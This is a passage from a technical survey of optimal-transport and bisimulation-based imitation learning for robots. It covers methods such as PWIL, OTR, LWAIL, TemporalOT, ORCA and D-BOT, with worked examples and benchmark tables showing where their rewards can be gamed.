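The removal in the third step keeps the agent from collecting twice for the same demonstrated state. Suppose a demonstrator moves through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and simplify the reward to $e^{-\text{distance}}$. An exact copy earns 1 at each step, for a total of 4. An agent that stands still at 0 earns 1 for its first step, but then it has to match positions 1, 2 and 3 from where it stands, which earns 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. Its total is 1.55. If demonstrated states never ran out, standing still would also earn 4. Dadashi and colleagues tested that version, and its performance dropped significantly on the ant, the walker and the half-cheetah. (Removal does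 nothing about order, so an agent that visits the four positions backward still earns 4.)

PWIL's reward is always positive, so it can still favor long runs. Suppose position 3 is a goal that ends the run, and the limit is six steps. Going straight to the goal earns 4. Walking to position 2 and waiting there earns 4.20, because the three extra steps add 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Discriminator-Actor-Critic's remedy is to treat the end as a state that lasts until the time limit. The demonstration then becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, and the agent earns 6 for finishing and 4.10 for waiting. Dadashi and colleagues did this in a simulated door-opening task where the run stopped once the door was open, and the agent learned to open it consistently.

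PWIL outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic on four of six simulated robots, matched it on the walker and did worse on a reaching arm. With PWIL, the humanoid learned to run from a single demonstration and scored over 7,000. In earlier work, a score of 5,000 counted as solving the task, though the robot can get that score by standing. The researchers tried 729 configurations of Discriminator-Actor-Critic on the humanoid, and only 7 averaged above 1,000.

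Two of PWIL's design choices contributed to its performance. The agent's memory started full of demonstrated steps labeled with the maximum reward, and removing them hurt performance, especially on the walker and the ant. The ground cost also divided each coordinate by its spread in the demonstrations, which put joint angles and velocities on comparable scales. With plain Euclidean distance, performance fell significantly on every robot except the hopper.

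### Labeling behavior that is already on record

If the agent's data already exist, the transport plan doesn't have to be built greedily. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a large set of recorded runs without rewards, plus one demonstration. Its method, OTR, computes a nearly optimal transport plan from each run to the demonstration. It then labels each state with a reward, which is minus the cost of moving that state's share, passed through an exponential like PWIL's. A standard offline algorithm learns a policy from the labeled data. The agent doesn't act during training, which should reduce the opportunity for exploitation, though the researchers didn't test this.

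OTR compares states by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their size. Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024), in *Align Your Intents*, replaced it with a learned cost in a method called AILOT. They trained a network $\psi$ on the recordings so that the squared distance between $\psi(s)$ and $\psi(s')$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps between the two states. In the raw coordinates, states many steps apart can be closer than states a few steps apart. Their cost also compares where each run is $k$ steps later, so the agent has to be in a similar place and heading the same way:

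$$c_{ij}=\lVert\psi(s_i)-\psi(s_j^D)\rVert^2+\lVert\psi(s_{i+k})-\psi(s_{j+k}^D)\rVert^2.$$

The table gives total scores with one demonstration, where 100 per dataset is roughly expert level:

| Labels | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Ant in a maze (6 datasets) | Robot hand (8 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's true reward | 692 | 391 | 118 |
| OTR | 686 | 396 | 122 |
| AILOT | 733 | 428 | 162 |

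Labels from one demonstration worked about as well as the true reward or better. This is less surprising in the mazes, where the true reward arrives only at the goal, because a reward at every step is easier to learn from. Nearly all of the robot hand's total score comes from two datasets of a pen task, and every method scored close to zero on most of the other datasets. AILOT also taught the hopper to do a backflip when the recorded runs contained only random movement.

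These labels are less dependable on other data. In tests by Yan and colleagues on a different mix of recorded runs, OTR performed poorly on most tasks, and replacing the cosine distance with the Euclidean one changed the results considerably. They suspect the matching is the cause, because OTR matches each run separately to the whole demonstration, so a good run and a bad one can get similar labels.

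### Learning which states are close

Yan and colleagues' method, PW-DICE, also learns from recordings alone. It optimizes the transport plan and the occupancy measure together, requiring that some policy could produce that occupancy. It then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to the ones that policy would take. Two KL penalties make the problem solvable and keep the answer close to the recorded data.

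Because PW-DICE works from the primal form, it can use any ground cost. The ground cost it uses has two parts. The first is the squared distance between learned descriptions of the two states. A network learns these descriptions by pulling together states that follow each other in the recordings and pushing other pairs apart. The second part depends on a density ratio and is meant to favor states that the demonstrator visits more often than the other recorded agents do.

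In the ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), the learned distance and the density ratio each did poorly alone, as did plain Euclidean distance. Combining the density ratio with either the learned distance or cosine distance worked well. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the density ratio, which is the quantity used to compute an f-divergence.

PW-DICE also came closer to the demonstrator's reward than two f-divergence methods in small random environments with 20 states. Geometry doesn't explain that result, because the researchers set the cost between any two different states to 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to total variation. A learned cost had a clearer advantage when they scrambled the state's coordinates with a random matrix. In that test, PW-DICE generally performed better than the f-divergence method they compared it with.

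The most direct test of a learned ground cost so far comes from Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, LWAIL, keeps the critic and the gradient penalty but changes the coordinates the critic sees. Before imitation starts, a network trains on 10,000 state changes produced by random actions, without any rewards or action labels. It learns to predict how often an agent that starts in state $s$ and heads for goal $z$ will visit state $s_+$, with later visits counting less:

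$$V(s,s_+,z)=\phi(s)^{\top}\,T(z)\,\psi(s_+).$$

The prediction depends on the starting state only through $\phi(s)$, so $\phi$ describes a state by what can be reached from it. LWAIL then freezes $\phi$ and gives the critic $\phi(s)$ instead of $s$. The gradient penalty still enforces a Euclidean ground cost, but now between values of $\phi$, so two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall no longer have to count as close.

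Yang and colleagues first tried this on a ball in a small U-shaped maze. They report that the learned reward followed the maze's layout better with the new coordinates, and the agent outperformed one trained on the true reward, which is paid only at the goal. In two larger mazes, they added random noise to the ball's starting state, so that it began somewhere the demonstration didn't cover:

| Starting noise | Medium maze, learned cost | Medium maze, raw coordinates | Large maze, learned cost | Large maze, raw coordinates |
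|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 118 | 157 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 143 | −17 | 157 | −11 |
| 0.5 | 135 | −17 | 157 | −11 |

A cost computed from raw coordinates was good enough when the ball could follow the demonstration from the start. When the ball started elsewhere, the agent scored lower than a random policy. When a simulated ant had to walk through a small maze, the agent scored 35 with the learned cost and 0.03 with raw coordinates. An offline method based on f-divergences scored 44, although its designers had chosen a divergence for each task.

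On locomotion tasks, each agent had one demonstration and a million practice steps. GAIL also had the demonstrator's actions, while LWAIL saw only states:

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | 109 | 90 | 107 | 91 | 99 |
| LWAIL with raw coordinates | 108 | 86 | 62 | 41 | 74 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic, states only | 109 | 62 | 45 | 113 | 82 |
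| PWIL | 79 | 21 | 84 | 106 | 72 |
| GAIL | 8 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

LWAIL had the best average of the 15 methods compared, followed by a diffusion-based method that averaged 93. The learned cost helped most on the walker and the ant, though several other methods still beat LWAIL on the ant.

The ablations make it harder to credit the gain to the learned cost alone. Two simpler ways of learning a state representation both averaged 87, achieving about half of the gain. When Yang and colleagues added their learned coordinates to an older Wasserstein method, its average fell from 90 to 53. Replacing LWAIL's reinforcement learning algorithm with either of two common alternatives lowered its average to 25 or 29, a much bigger loss than going back to raw coordinates. LWAIL also squashes the critic's output to between 0 and 1, so on the robots whose runs end when they fall, the agent is rewarded for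 staying up.

The learned coordinates weren't sensitive to the random data. Using a hundred times as much gave an average of 96, and using the demonstrator's data instead gave 97. Small random disturbances to the agent's actions did little harm, but large ones cut the average to 46.

### Hazards and dead ends

A cost based on reachability seems suited to the cliff example. If the distance from the agent to the demonstrator were the number of steps needed to get back to the demonstrator's line, it would be finite for agent B but infinite for agent A, which can't return after stepping off the line.

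The learned costs don't quite measure that. PW-DICE pulls the descriptions of consecutive states together, and a fall takes only one step, so training pulls the last position on the cliff toward the first one beyond it. Getting back is impossible, but the distance between two descriptions doesn't capture this because it is the same in both directions.

LWAIL should do better, because very different states are reachable from the two positions, but this depends on the random data. If the simulator ends each run at the edge, no recorded movement starts beyond it. The network then has to extrapolate what is reachable from there, and its nearest examples are safe positions a few centimeters inland.

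Even a perfect reachability cost detects only hazards that limit what the agent can reach afterward, and many hazards don't. Suppose there is a cycle lane where the cliff was. An agent that walks 1 cm into the lane can cause a serious crash, then step back onto the pavement and still reach everything it could reach before. Random movement data don't show that the crash matters. The mazes couldn't reveal this weakness because their walls block the agent without hurting anybody.

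Some dead ends aren't hazards. A robot that shuts itself down when a sensor fails can't reach any other state until somebody restarts it. A reachability cost could put that shutdown as far from the demonstrator's behavior as a fall from the cliff.

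## Which trajectory distances notice steps that are skipped or done out of order?

A nurse giving an injection disinfects the patient's arm, injects, and then bandages it. A robot that bandages first and disinfects last could produce the same video frames in reverse order. A Wasserstein distance computed over single frames can't tell the two apart, whatever the ground cost. Most attempts to fix this come from work on robots that learn a task from one or a few videos.

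### Rewards from matching video frames

In these systems the agent practices the task, and a program scores each attempt by matching its video to the demonstrator's:

1. An image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers) processes every frame of both videos. A common choice is ResNet-50, which learned to recognize objects in photographs.
2. The program computes the distance $c(o_i,o^D_j)$ between each agent frame $o_i$ and each demonstration frame $o^D_j$, usually the cosine distance.
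3. As OTR does for recorded runs, it gives all the frames in a video equal weight, finds the cheapest transport plan $\mu$ and charges each agent frame for its share of the cost:

$$r_i=-\sum_j c(o_i,o^D_j)\,\mu(i,j).$$

The agent then keeps practicing with the new rewards. The program doesn't need to know the demonstrator's actions.

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with the standard optimal transport reward. It ignores order, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that waits and then moves on from one that moves on and comes back. It also depends on the whole run, so two runs that begin identically can receive different rewards for the identical part, which may make training less stable.

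### Five attempts at an injection

Suppose the nurse's video has three frames: swab, inject, bandage. The robot takes six steps. Between injecting and bandaging, it spends one step reaching, which resembles nothing in the video. The distance between two frames is 0 if they are the same kind and 1 otherwise.

The table shows scores for five runs under plain optimal transport and three proposed fixes, explained below. The failures are based on counterexamples in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The first three measures are costs, counted in mismatched steps, so lower is better, while ORCA is a reward, so higher is better.

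| Run | Plain transport | Time warping | TemporalOT | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: swab, inject, reach, bandage ×3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.87 |
| Reversed: bandage ×3, reach, inject, swab | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Stalled: swab, inject ×5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.97 |
| Slow: swab ×2, inject ×2, reach ×2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.74 |
| No swab: inject, reach, bandage ×4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.74 |

Under plain optimal transport, each demonstration frame must be matched to two of the robot's six steps. The prompt run has one bandage step too many and only one reaching step, so its cost is 2. The reversed run contains the same frames and has the same cost. The slow run also has a cost of 2, even though it never reaches the bandage. The stalled run has a higher cost because the plan must match steps to every demonstration frame, including the bandage.

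In *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) instead matched pairs of successive states, using a single demonstration and no actions. Their agents reached 95% to 105% of the demonstrator's score on four simulated robots and 74% on a humanoid. But each pair covers only two successive moments. If the nurse swabs for four frames and then injects for four, a robot that injects for four and then swabs for four still reproduces six of the seven pairs.

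### Dynamic time warping and the robot that waits

Dynamic time warping, a 1978 method for recognizing spoken words, matches frames between two videos to minimize the total distance, without ever going backward in either video. It matches the first frames to each other and the last frames to each other. In between, one frame in either video can match several consecutive frames in the other. The reversed run now has a distance of 5.

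However, any number of the robot's steps can match one demonstration frame. The stalled robot's first five steps match without penalty, and only its last, which must match the bandage, is a mismatch. The prompt robot also has one mismatch, for reaching, so the two tie. Discounting then favors the stalled robot, because its penalty comes three steps later. If reaching took two steps, the stalled robot would score higher even without discounting. Huey and colleagues saw this degenerate near-match in training, when an agent learning to pull a lever got stuck partway.

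### TemporalOT and the robot that never finishes

Fu and colleagues' TemporalOT keeps the transport plan but allows the agent's step $i$ to match only demonstration frames $i-k$ to $i+k$, with $k=10$ in most of their experiments. It also compares stretches of three frames instead of single frames, which makes the distances less noisy. They tested it with two demonstration videos on nine tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Agents succeeded 61% of the time on average, compared with 36% for plain optimal transport with the same discount factor.

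The time window assumes that the agent and the demonstrator work at a similar pace. In the injection example, the narrowest window assigns steps 1 and 2 to the swab, 3 and 4 to the injection, and 5 and 6 to the bandage. The prompt robot gets ahead of this schedule and has three mismatches. The slow robot never applies the bandage but scores best, because it has only two mismatches, both at the end. As the window widens, the distance approaches plain optimal transport, under which the prompt, slow and reversed runs all tie.

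Fu and colleagues tested the assumption by dropping frames from the video of a basketball task, in which the arm must put a ball in a basket. Success fell from 94% at normal speed to 77% at triple speed and 44% at quadruple speed. They note that the missing frames may have contained important information, so the change of pace may not be the only cause.

### ORCA's recursion

ORCA (short for "ordered coverage alignment"), by Huey and colleagues, estimates the chance that the agent has covered every demonstration frame in order. It starts by converting each distance into a score between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that the agent at step $t$ is doing what frame $j$ shows:

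$$P_{t,j}=\exp\big(-\lambda\,c(o_t,o^D_j)\big).$$

The coverage $C_{t,j}$ is the probability that the agent has completed frames 1 to $j$ in order by step $t$:

$$C_{t,j}=\max\big\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big\}.$$

The agent either covered frame $j$ earlier and keeps the credit, or is covering it now, which counts only as far as it has covered the frames before. For a video of $n$ frames, the reward is

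$$r_t=C_{t,n-1}\,P_{t,n}.$$

The last factor requires the agent to be in the final position at that moment, so it has to stay there to keep earning.

With $\lambda=1$, as in the experiments, $P$ is 1 for a matching frame and 0.37 for any other. Here are the prompt and reversed runs step by step:

| Step | Prompt run | $C_{t,1}$ | $C_{t,2}$ | Reward | Reversed run | $C_{t,1}$ | $C_{t,2}$ | Reward |
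|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swab | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | Bandage | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | Inject | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | Bandage | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Reach | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | Bandage | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Bandage | 1 | 1 | 1 | Reach | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Bandage | 1 | 1 | 1 | Inject | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 6 | Bandage | 1 | 1 | 1 | Swab | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The reversed robot eventually swabs, but by then it has stopped injecting, so its coverage of "swab, then inject" stays at 0.37. The stalled and slow robots never earn more than 0.37 per step.

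ORCA penalizes extra steps only through the time they take. Suppose the robot has 120 timesteps and gives a second injection before applying the bandage. This delays the bandage by two timesteps and lowers the total reward by about 1%, which is probably too small a penalty for giving a patient an extra injection.

### Tests with badly paced videos

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-World tasks with one video each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. The score is the number of steps the agent spends in a successful state divided by the demonstrator's number, so an agent that finishes sooner than the demonstrator can score above 1. ORCA normally spends the first half of training on TemporalOT's reward, and the fourth column gives the results without this pretraining.

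| Task | Plain transport | TemporalOT | ORCA, no pretraining | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Close door | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Open door | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Open window | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pull lever | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Insert block in hole | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Push cylinder | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
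| Basketball | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Push bottle with stick | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| Lock door | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, the best frame-matching method, and 0.01 for dynamic time warping. Five tasks account for about 90% of ORCA's total, and it scored below 0.05 on three others. A simple hand-written rule, which moves to the next frame only when the agent is close enough to the current one, averaged 0.16. Even this crude check on order and coverage therefore did better than frame matching when the pace was wrong.

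The other test had a simulated humanoid move its arms into four poses without falling over. There was no demonstrator, so the researchers made ten-frame videos by interpolating between the starting pose and the goal. The score is the number of successful steps out of 120:

| Pose | Plain transport | TemporalOT | ORCA, no pretraining | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm up | 5.4 | 5.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
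| Right arm up | 19.1 | 7.7 | 92.5 | 49.6 |
| Arms out | 3.8 | 1.6 | 72.7 | 8.5 |
| Arms down | 30.4 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 33.4 |
| Average | 14.7 | 6.6 | 62.7 | 43.3 |

With pretraining, ORCA scored 43.3, about three times the 14.7 that plain optimal transport averaged in Huey and colleagues' full results. They report a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method, but that figure compares ORCA with TemporalOT, which scored 6.55. ORCA scored even higher without pretraining. TemporalOT almost never succeeded on these poses, so pretraining with it mostly used up practice time.

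### Where ORCA gets stuck

Pretraining mattered most when the videos ran at the normal pace. At that pace, ORCA averaged 0.57 on the same ten arm tasks with pretraining and 0.33 without it, while plain optimal transport averaged 0.47.

In the stick task, the arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Without pretraining, ORCA's agent left the stick behind and went straight to the bottle, scoring zero. The arm starts near the stick, so it already got partial credit for the early frames and could earn more by hurrying to the later ones. TemporalOT's agent also failed the task, but it spent equal time on each stage. When ORCA started from TemporalOT's policy, it learned to pick up the stick first.

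The same weakness appears in the injection example if two steps look alike. Suppose the encoder barely distinguishes the swab frame from the inject frame, so the distance between them is 0.1 instead of 1. ORCA then gives 4.29 to the run without a swab, an unsafe near-match, and only 4.07 to the prompt run, which follows the correct procedure, because skipping the swab saves a step. The prompt run earns more only if the time limit is at least nine steps.

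Long videos may add to the difficulty, since coverage is the product of the probabilities of matching each frame. An agent that matches each frame with probability 0.95 has coverage of 21% for a 30-frame video, but only 0.6% for a 100-frame video. A frame that the agent can never reproduce also lowers every later reward, and Huey and colleagues expect training to fail in that case.

All the methods in this section depend on the image encoder. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to put a brown block in a hole copied the arm's movements but ignored the block, which was almost the same color as the table. Huey and colleagues slowed or sped up parts of the videos for three tasks. ORCA scored higher than TemporalOT throughout, but its failed agents similarly followed the general motion and missed details such as lining up the gripper.

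On the humanoid, standard encoders gave such noisy rewards that training failed with every measure. The researchers then trained a network on about 9,000 images to predict the robot's joint positions. When the robot fell over, the images no longer resembled the training data, and the network predicted that the robot was still upright, so falling earned a high reward. They fixed this with another network that detects unfamiliar images and scales the reward down.

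### Learning the early steps first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, found another reason agents skip early steps. On the basketball task, their agent swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket. When they had it copy only the first part of the video, it quickly learned to grasp the ball.

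Because of the later rewards, the agent learned not to lift the ball. While practicing the full task, it sometimes lifted the ball, but then it usually dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. Those runs earned more at the start but much less afterward than runs where the agent swept the ball aside and followed the demonstrated path with an empty gripper.

Automatic discount scheduling (ADS) starts with a low discount factor, so that later rewards hardly count, and raises it as the agent improves. To measure progress, it finds the most similar demonstration frame for each agent frame and looks for the longest increasing sequence among their positions. If the positions are 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the longest increasing sequence has five members (1, 2, 4, 5, 7, for example). The agent has mastered $k$ steps when its sequence is at least 90% as long as the shortest one between two demonstrations.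 The discount factor is then

$$\gamma=0.2^{1/k},$$

which gives 0.85 for 10 steps and 0.98 for 100. On the basketball task, it stayed level while the agent was learning to grasp and lift the ball.

With ten demonstration videos, ADS had the highest final success rate on seven of nine Meta-World tasks. In Fu and colleagues' later tests, which used two videos and moved the goal between runs, it averaged only 36%, about the same as plain optimal transport with a fixed discount factor of 0.9. ADS may have done worse there because it sets its standard by comparing demonstrations with each other, and two videos allow only one comparison.

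ADS uses order to decide when later rewards should count, but it still computes those rewards with plain optimal transport. It can help an agent that gives up on a difficult early step, but not when a run with the steps in the wrong order scores as well as one in the right order.

### Matching short stretches

*FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, October 2026) compares 32 steps of the agent's behavior with eight randomly chosen stretches of the demonstrations instead of matching whole videos, and gives the closest stretches the most weight. The physics simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate directly how a small change in each action would affect the match. With the same amount of practice, a simulated lower body with 152 muscles reached 91% of the demonstrator's score, compared with 22% for the best earlier method tested.

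Cândido Ramos and colleagues state that this approach doesn't solve the problems of order and coverage that ORCA addresses. An agent can match one stretch of the demonstration well and repeat it without attempting the others. For example, a robot nurse trained this way could score well by repeatedly swabbing a patient's arm and never moving on to the next step. All their tests involved running, walking or hopping, where repeating the same movement is the task.

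## What does a bisimulation metric add?

A bisimulation metric measures the distance between states by both their immediate and later outcomes. It is defined recursively, so two states are close if they give similar rewards now and lead to states that are themselves close. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers use it to decide whether two systems behave alike. In reinforcement learning, researchers have mainly used it to simplify what an agent sees by merging states whose differences don't matter to its task.

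### A distance defined in terms of itself

Fix a policy, and let $r(s)$ be its average reward in state $s$ and $P(\cdot|s)$ its distribution over next states. The metric is the solution of

$$d(s,t)=|r(s)-r(t)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s),\,P(\cdot|t)\big),$$

where $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance with $d$ itself as the ground cost. That sounds circular, but it is easy to compute. Start with every distance at zero, work out the right-hand side, use the results as the new distances, and repeat. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the remaining error in every round, so the numbers settle on a single answer (the fixed point).

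This example returns to the walk along the cliff. The walker gets a reward of 1 for every step it isn't lying at the bottom, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it steps off the edge, it still gets the reward for one step, while it is in the air. There is now also a crumbling ledge that gives way with probability 10% at each step. The table compares each position with the demonstrator's path.

| Position | Difference in reward now | What follows | Distance from the path |
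|---|---|---|---|
| Farther inland | 0 | Same as on the path | 0 |
| Crumbling ledge | 0 | 10% chance of the bottom, otherwise the ledge again | 4.7 |
| Over the edge | 0 | The bottom | 9 |
| The bottom | 1 | The bottom again | 10 |

The distance in the last row satisfies $d=1+0.9d$, so it is 10. A walker just over the edge arrives at the bottom one step later, so its distance is $0.9\times10=9$. The distance for the ledge satisfies $d=0.9\,(0.9d+0.1\times10)$, so it is about 4.74. After 50 rounds of the calculation, the largest error is about 0.05.

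A Euclidean ground cost ranked the agent that went over the edge above the agent that stayed inland. The bisimulation metric reverses that ranking. It requires a reward that drops when an agent falls, but it doesn't require a map of the edge.

### The bound on value

The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward the policy can expect from there. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that

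$$|V(s)-V(t)|\le d(s,t).$$

The argument uses the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, where a critic's values at two states can't differ by more than the distance $d$ between them. Suppose the bound holds for the states one step later. Then $V$ satisfies the constraint on a critic, so the average values of the next states can't differ by more than $W_d$. Adding the difference in immediate reward gives the bound for the current states.

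The bound is tight in the cliff example, where the path is worth 10, the ledge 5.3, a position over the edge 1 and the bottom 0. But it can also be very loose. If one agent earns rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on while another earns 0, 1, 0, 1, their values are 5.3 and 4.7, but their distance is 10 because their rewards differ at every step. So although a small distance guarantees similar values, agents that are far apart can have similar values too.

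### All actions, or only the ones the agent takes

The original metric, which Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup proposed in 2004, has no policy in it. It compares two states under every action and keeps the largest difference:

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|t,a)\big)\Big).$$

The bisimulation metric bounds the difference between two states' optimal values, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. In one of Castro's examples, action *a* gives a reward of $K$ per step in one state and nothing in the other, while action *b* does the reverse. Both states have an optimal value of $10K$, so the difference is zero, but the distance between them is $10K$. An action that no sensible agent would take can also inflate the distance.

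Castro's policy-specific metric, defined at the start of this section, compares only what the policy does, which usually makes it the better choice for comparing agents. Suppose, though, that our walkers could also sidestep 20 cm toward the sea. This is fatal from 10 cm inland but not from 50 cm, so the original metric puts the two paths 8.1 apart. The policy-specific metric puts them zero apart as long as no walker sidesteps. The original metric is more informative if we want to know what happens when a walker slips, and Castro notes that worst-case comparison can be desirable for guaranteeing safe behavior.

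Averaging over the policy's actions can also hide differences between states. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example where the policy takes different actions in two states but earns the same average reward, and the metric assigns them a distance of zero. The metric can similarly fail to distinguish a steady reward of 0.5 from a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 1.

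Their fix is to draw one action from each state independently and average the absolute difference in reward. This distance separates more states, and they report better performance on simulated control tasks. As an imitation reward, though, it would not always rank an exact copy of the demonstrator as the closest match. Suppose a demonstrator earns 1 on 90% of steps and 0 on the rest. An exact copy, drawn independently, earns a different reward from the demonstrator on 18% of steps, while an agent that always earns 1 differs on only 10%.

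### Neither process sees the other's future

So far the metric compares two states under one policy. It can also compare an agent with a demonstrator if we treat each as a process that moves randomly from state to state and measure the distance between their starting states. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) proves that this distance is a transport distance between whole runs, with one restriction on the transport plan.

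A plan here is a rule for running the two processes side by side so that each still behaves as it would alone. Its cost is the discounted sum of the ground cost between the two current states:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,c(x_t,y_t).$$

The transport plan must be bicausal, meaning that neither process may depend on what the other will do later. With $c(x,y)=|r(x)-r(y)|$, the smallest value of the transport objective over such plans is exactly the bisimulation distance. The recursion works because a plan only has to specify, for each pair of current states, how to pair the next ones.

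Suppose two delivery robots each arrive on time half the time. One randomly takes a clear or a blocked road as it sets out, and the other meets a random obstacle at the last corner. Each run takes two steps and gives a reward of 1 for arriving on time. An ordinary transport plan can match on-time runs with on-time runs and late runs with late runs, which gives a distance of zero, but this matching uses the outcome at the last corner before it has happened. A time-respecting plan can't use that information, so the matched outcomes disagree half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distance is then $0.9^2\times0.5\approx0.41$. The difference could matter to a supervisor, who has time to intervene when a robot is already on a blocked road.

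Some papers multiply the ground cost by $1-\gamma$, which turns the total into a weighted average. Zhu and colleagues point out that the value bound must then be rescaled, so the difference in value is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$.

### Two ways around a ring

Consider an example with three states in a ring, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The demonstrator starts at 0 and moves clockwise. One agent moves counterclockwise, and another waits one step before moving clockwise. The ground cost is 0 for the same state and 1 for different states, the discount factor is 0.9, and the distance is in its averaged form.

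| Agent | Total variation, states | Total variation, successive pairs | Time-matched mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterclockwise | 0.033 | 1 | 0.631 |
| Clockwise, one step late | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Both directions visit the three states almost equally often, and the small difference of 0.033 arises only because earlier steps count for more. The counterclockwise agent is in the same state as the demonstrator only at the start and on every third step after that. Those steps carry 36.9% of the weight, which leaves a mismatch of 63.1%.

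People use examples like this to recommend the bisimulation metric, but comparing successive pairs also detects the difference, with a total variation of 1. The late starter shows the drawback of matching states by time step. It does what the demonstrator does, but one step behind, so the two are never again in the same state at the same time. The time-matched distance ranks it below the agent going the wrong way, while comparing successive pairs ranks it above. Dynamic time warping would add almost no penalty for the delay.

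### The blocks again

The metric does better with the robot that can stack blocks only slowly. Pay 1 for every second that the blocks are standing, and discount by 0.95 per second. A fast stack is up after 3 seconds, a slow one after 10, and a collapsed one never. The distances are

$$\text{fast to collapse: }\sum_{t\ge3}0.95^t=17.1,\qquad \text{fast to slow: }\sum_{t=3}^{9}0.95^t=5.2.$$

The penalty for a slow success is therefore about 0.30 times the penalty for a collapse. This ratio is the number $d$ that somebody had to pick by hand earlier, but here it follows from the reward and the discount.

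The restriction on the plan also changes which robot is closest. Suppose the robot decides at the start whether to stack slowly or knock the pile over, and the person's occasional accident happens two seconds in. In the table, the distance from a fast stack to a collapse is 1.

| Robot | Ordinary transport plan | Time-respecting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always collapses | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time | 0.29 | 0.35 |
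| Always stacks slowly | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An ordinary plan can pair the robot's collapses with the person's, so the closest robot is one that copies the person's 5% accident rate. Under a time-respecting plan, the robot's behavior can't depend on accidents the person hasn't had yet. Nearly all the robot's collapses then coincide with the person's successes, so the closest robot is one that never fails.

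That result depends on timing. If the robot's accidents could happen at the same moment as the person's, the plan could pair them again. The metric also still doesn't measure whether one behavior is better than another, so a robot that finished in 2 seconds would score as less similar than one that took exactly 3.

### Training an imitator on the metric

*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) showed how to train an agent to reduce this distance. Its method, D-BOT (Differentiable Bicausal Optimal Transport), needs only recordings of the demonstrator's successive states, without actions, and alternates between two steps.

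It begins by finding the best time-respecting plan between the demonstrator and the current agent, a linear program that an existing algorithm solves from sampled moves. The solution gives two quantities. The first, $\lambda(x|y)$, is the probability under the plan that the demonstrator is in state $x$ when the agent is in $y$. The second, $\alpha(x,y,y')$, is how much the distance would fall if the agent moved from $y$ to $y'$ slightly more often while the demonstrator was in $x$.

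Those quantities give the direction in which to change the policy. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\nu_\theta(y,y')$ for how often the agent makes each move, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, d=-\sum_{x,y,y'}\lambda(x|y)\,\alpha(x,y,y')\,\nabla_\theta\,\nu_\theta(y,y').$$

There is no need to differentiate through the linear program. The plan and the prices are already optimal, so small changes in them have no first-order effect on the distance. The formula amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

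$$r(y,y')=\sum_x\lambda(x|y)\,\alpha(x,y,y').$$

The paper prints this reward with a minus sign, but its gradient formula requires a plus for the agent to get closer to the demonstrator. The reward is assigned to each move rather than each state, so clockwise and counterclockwise moves can receive different rewards. D-BOT trains the policy to convergence on each reward before computing the next one, which seems risky for the same reason as freezing the washing machine's reward.

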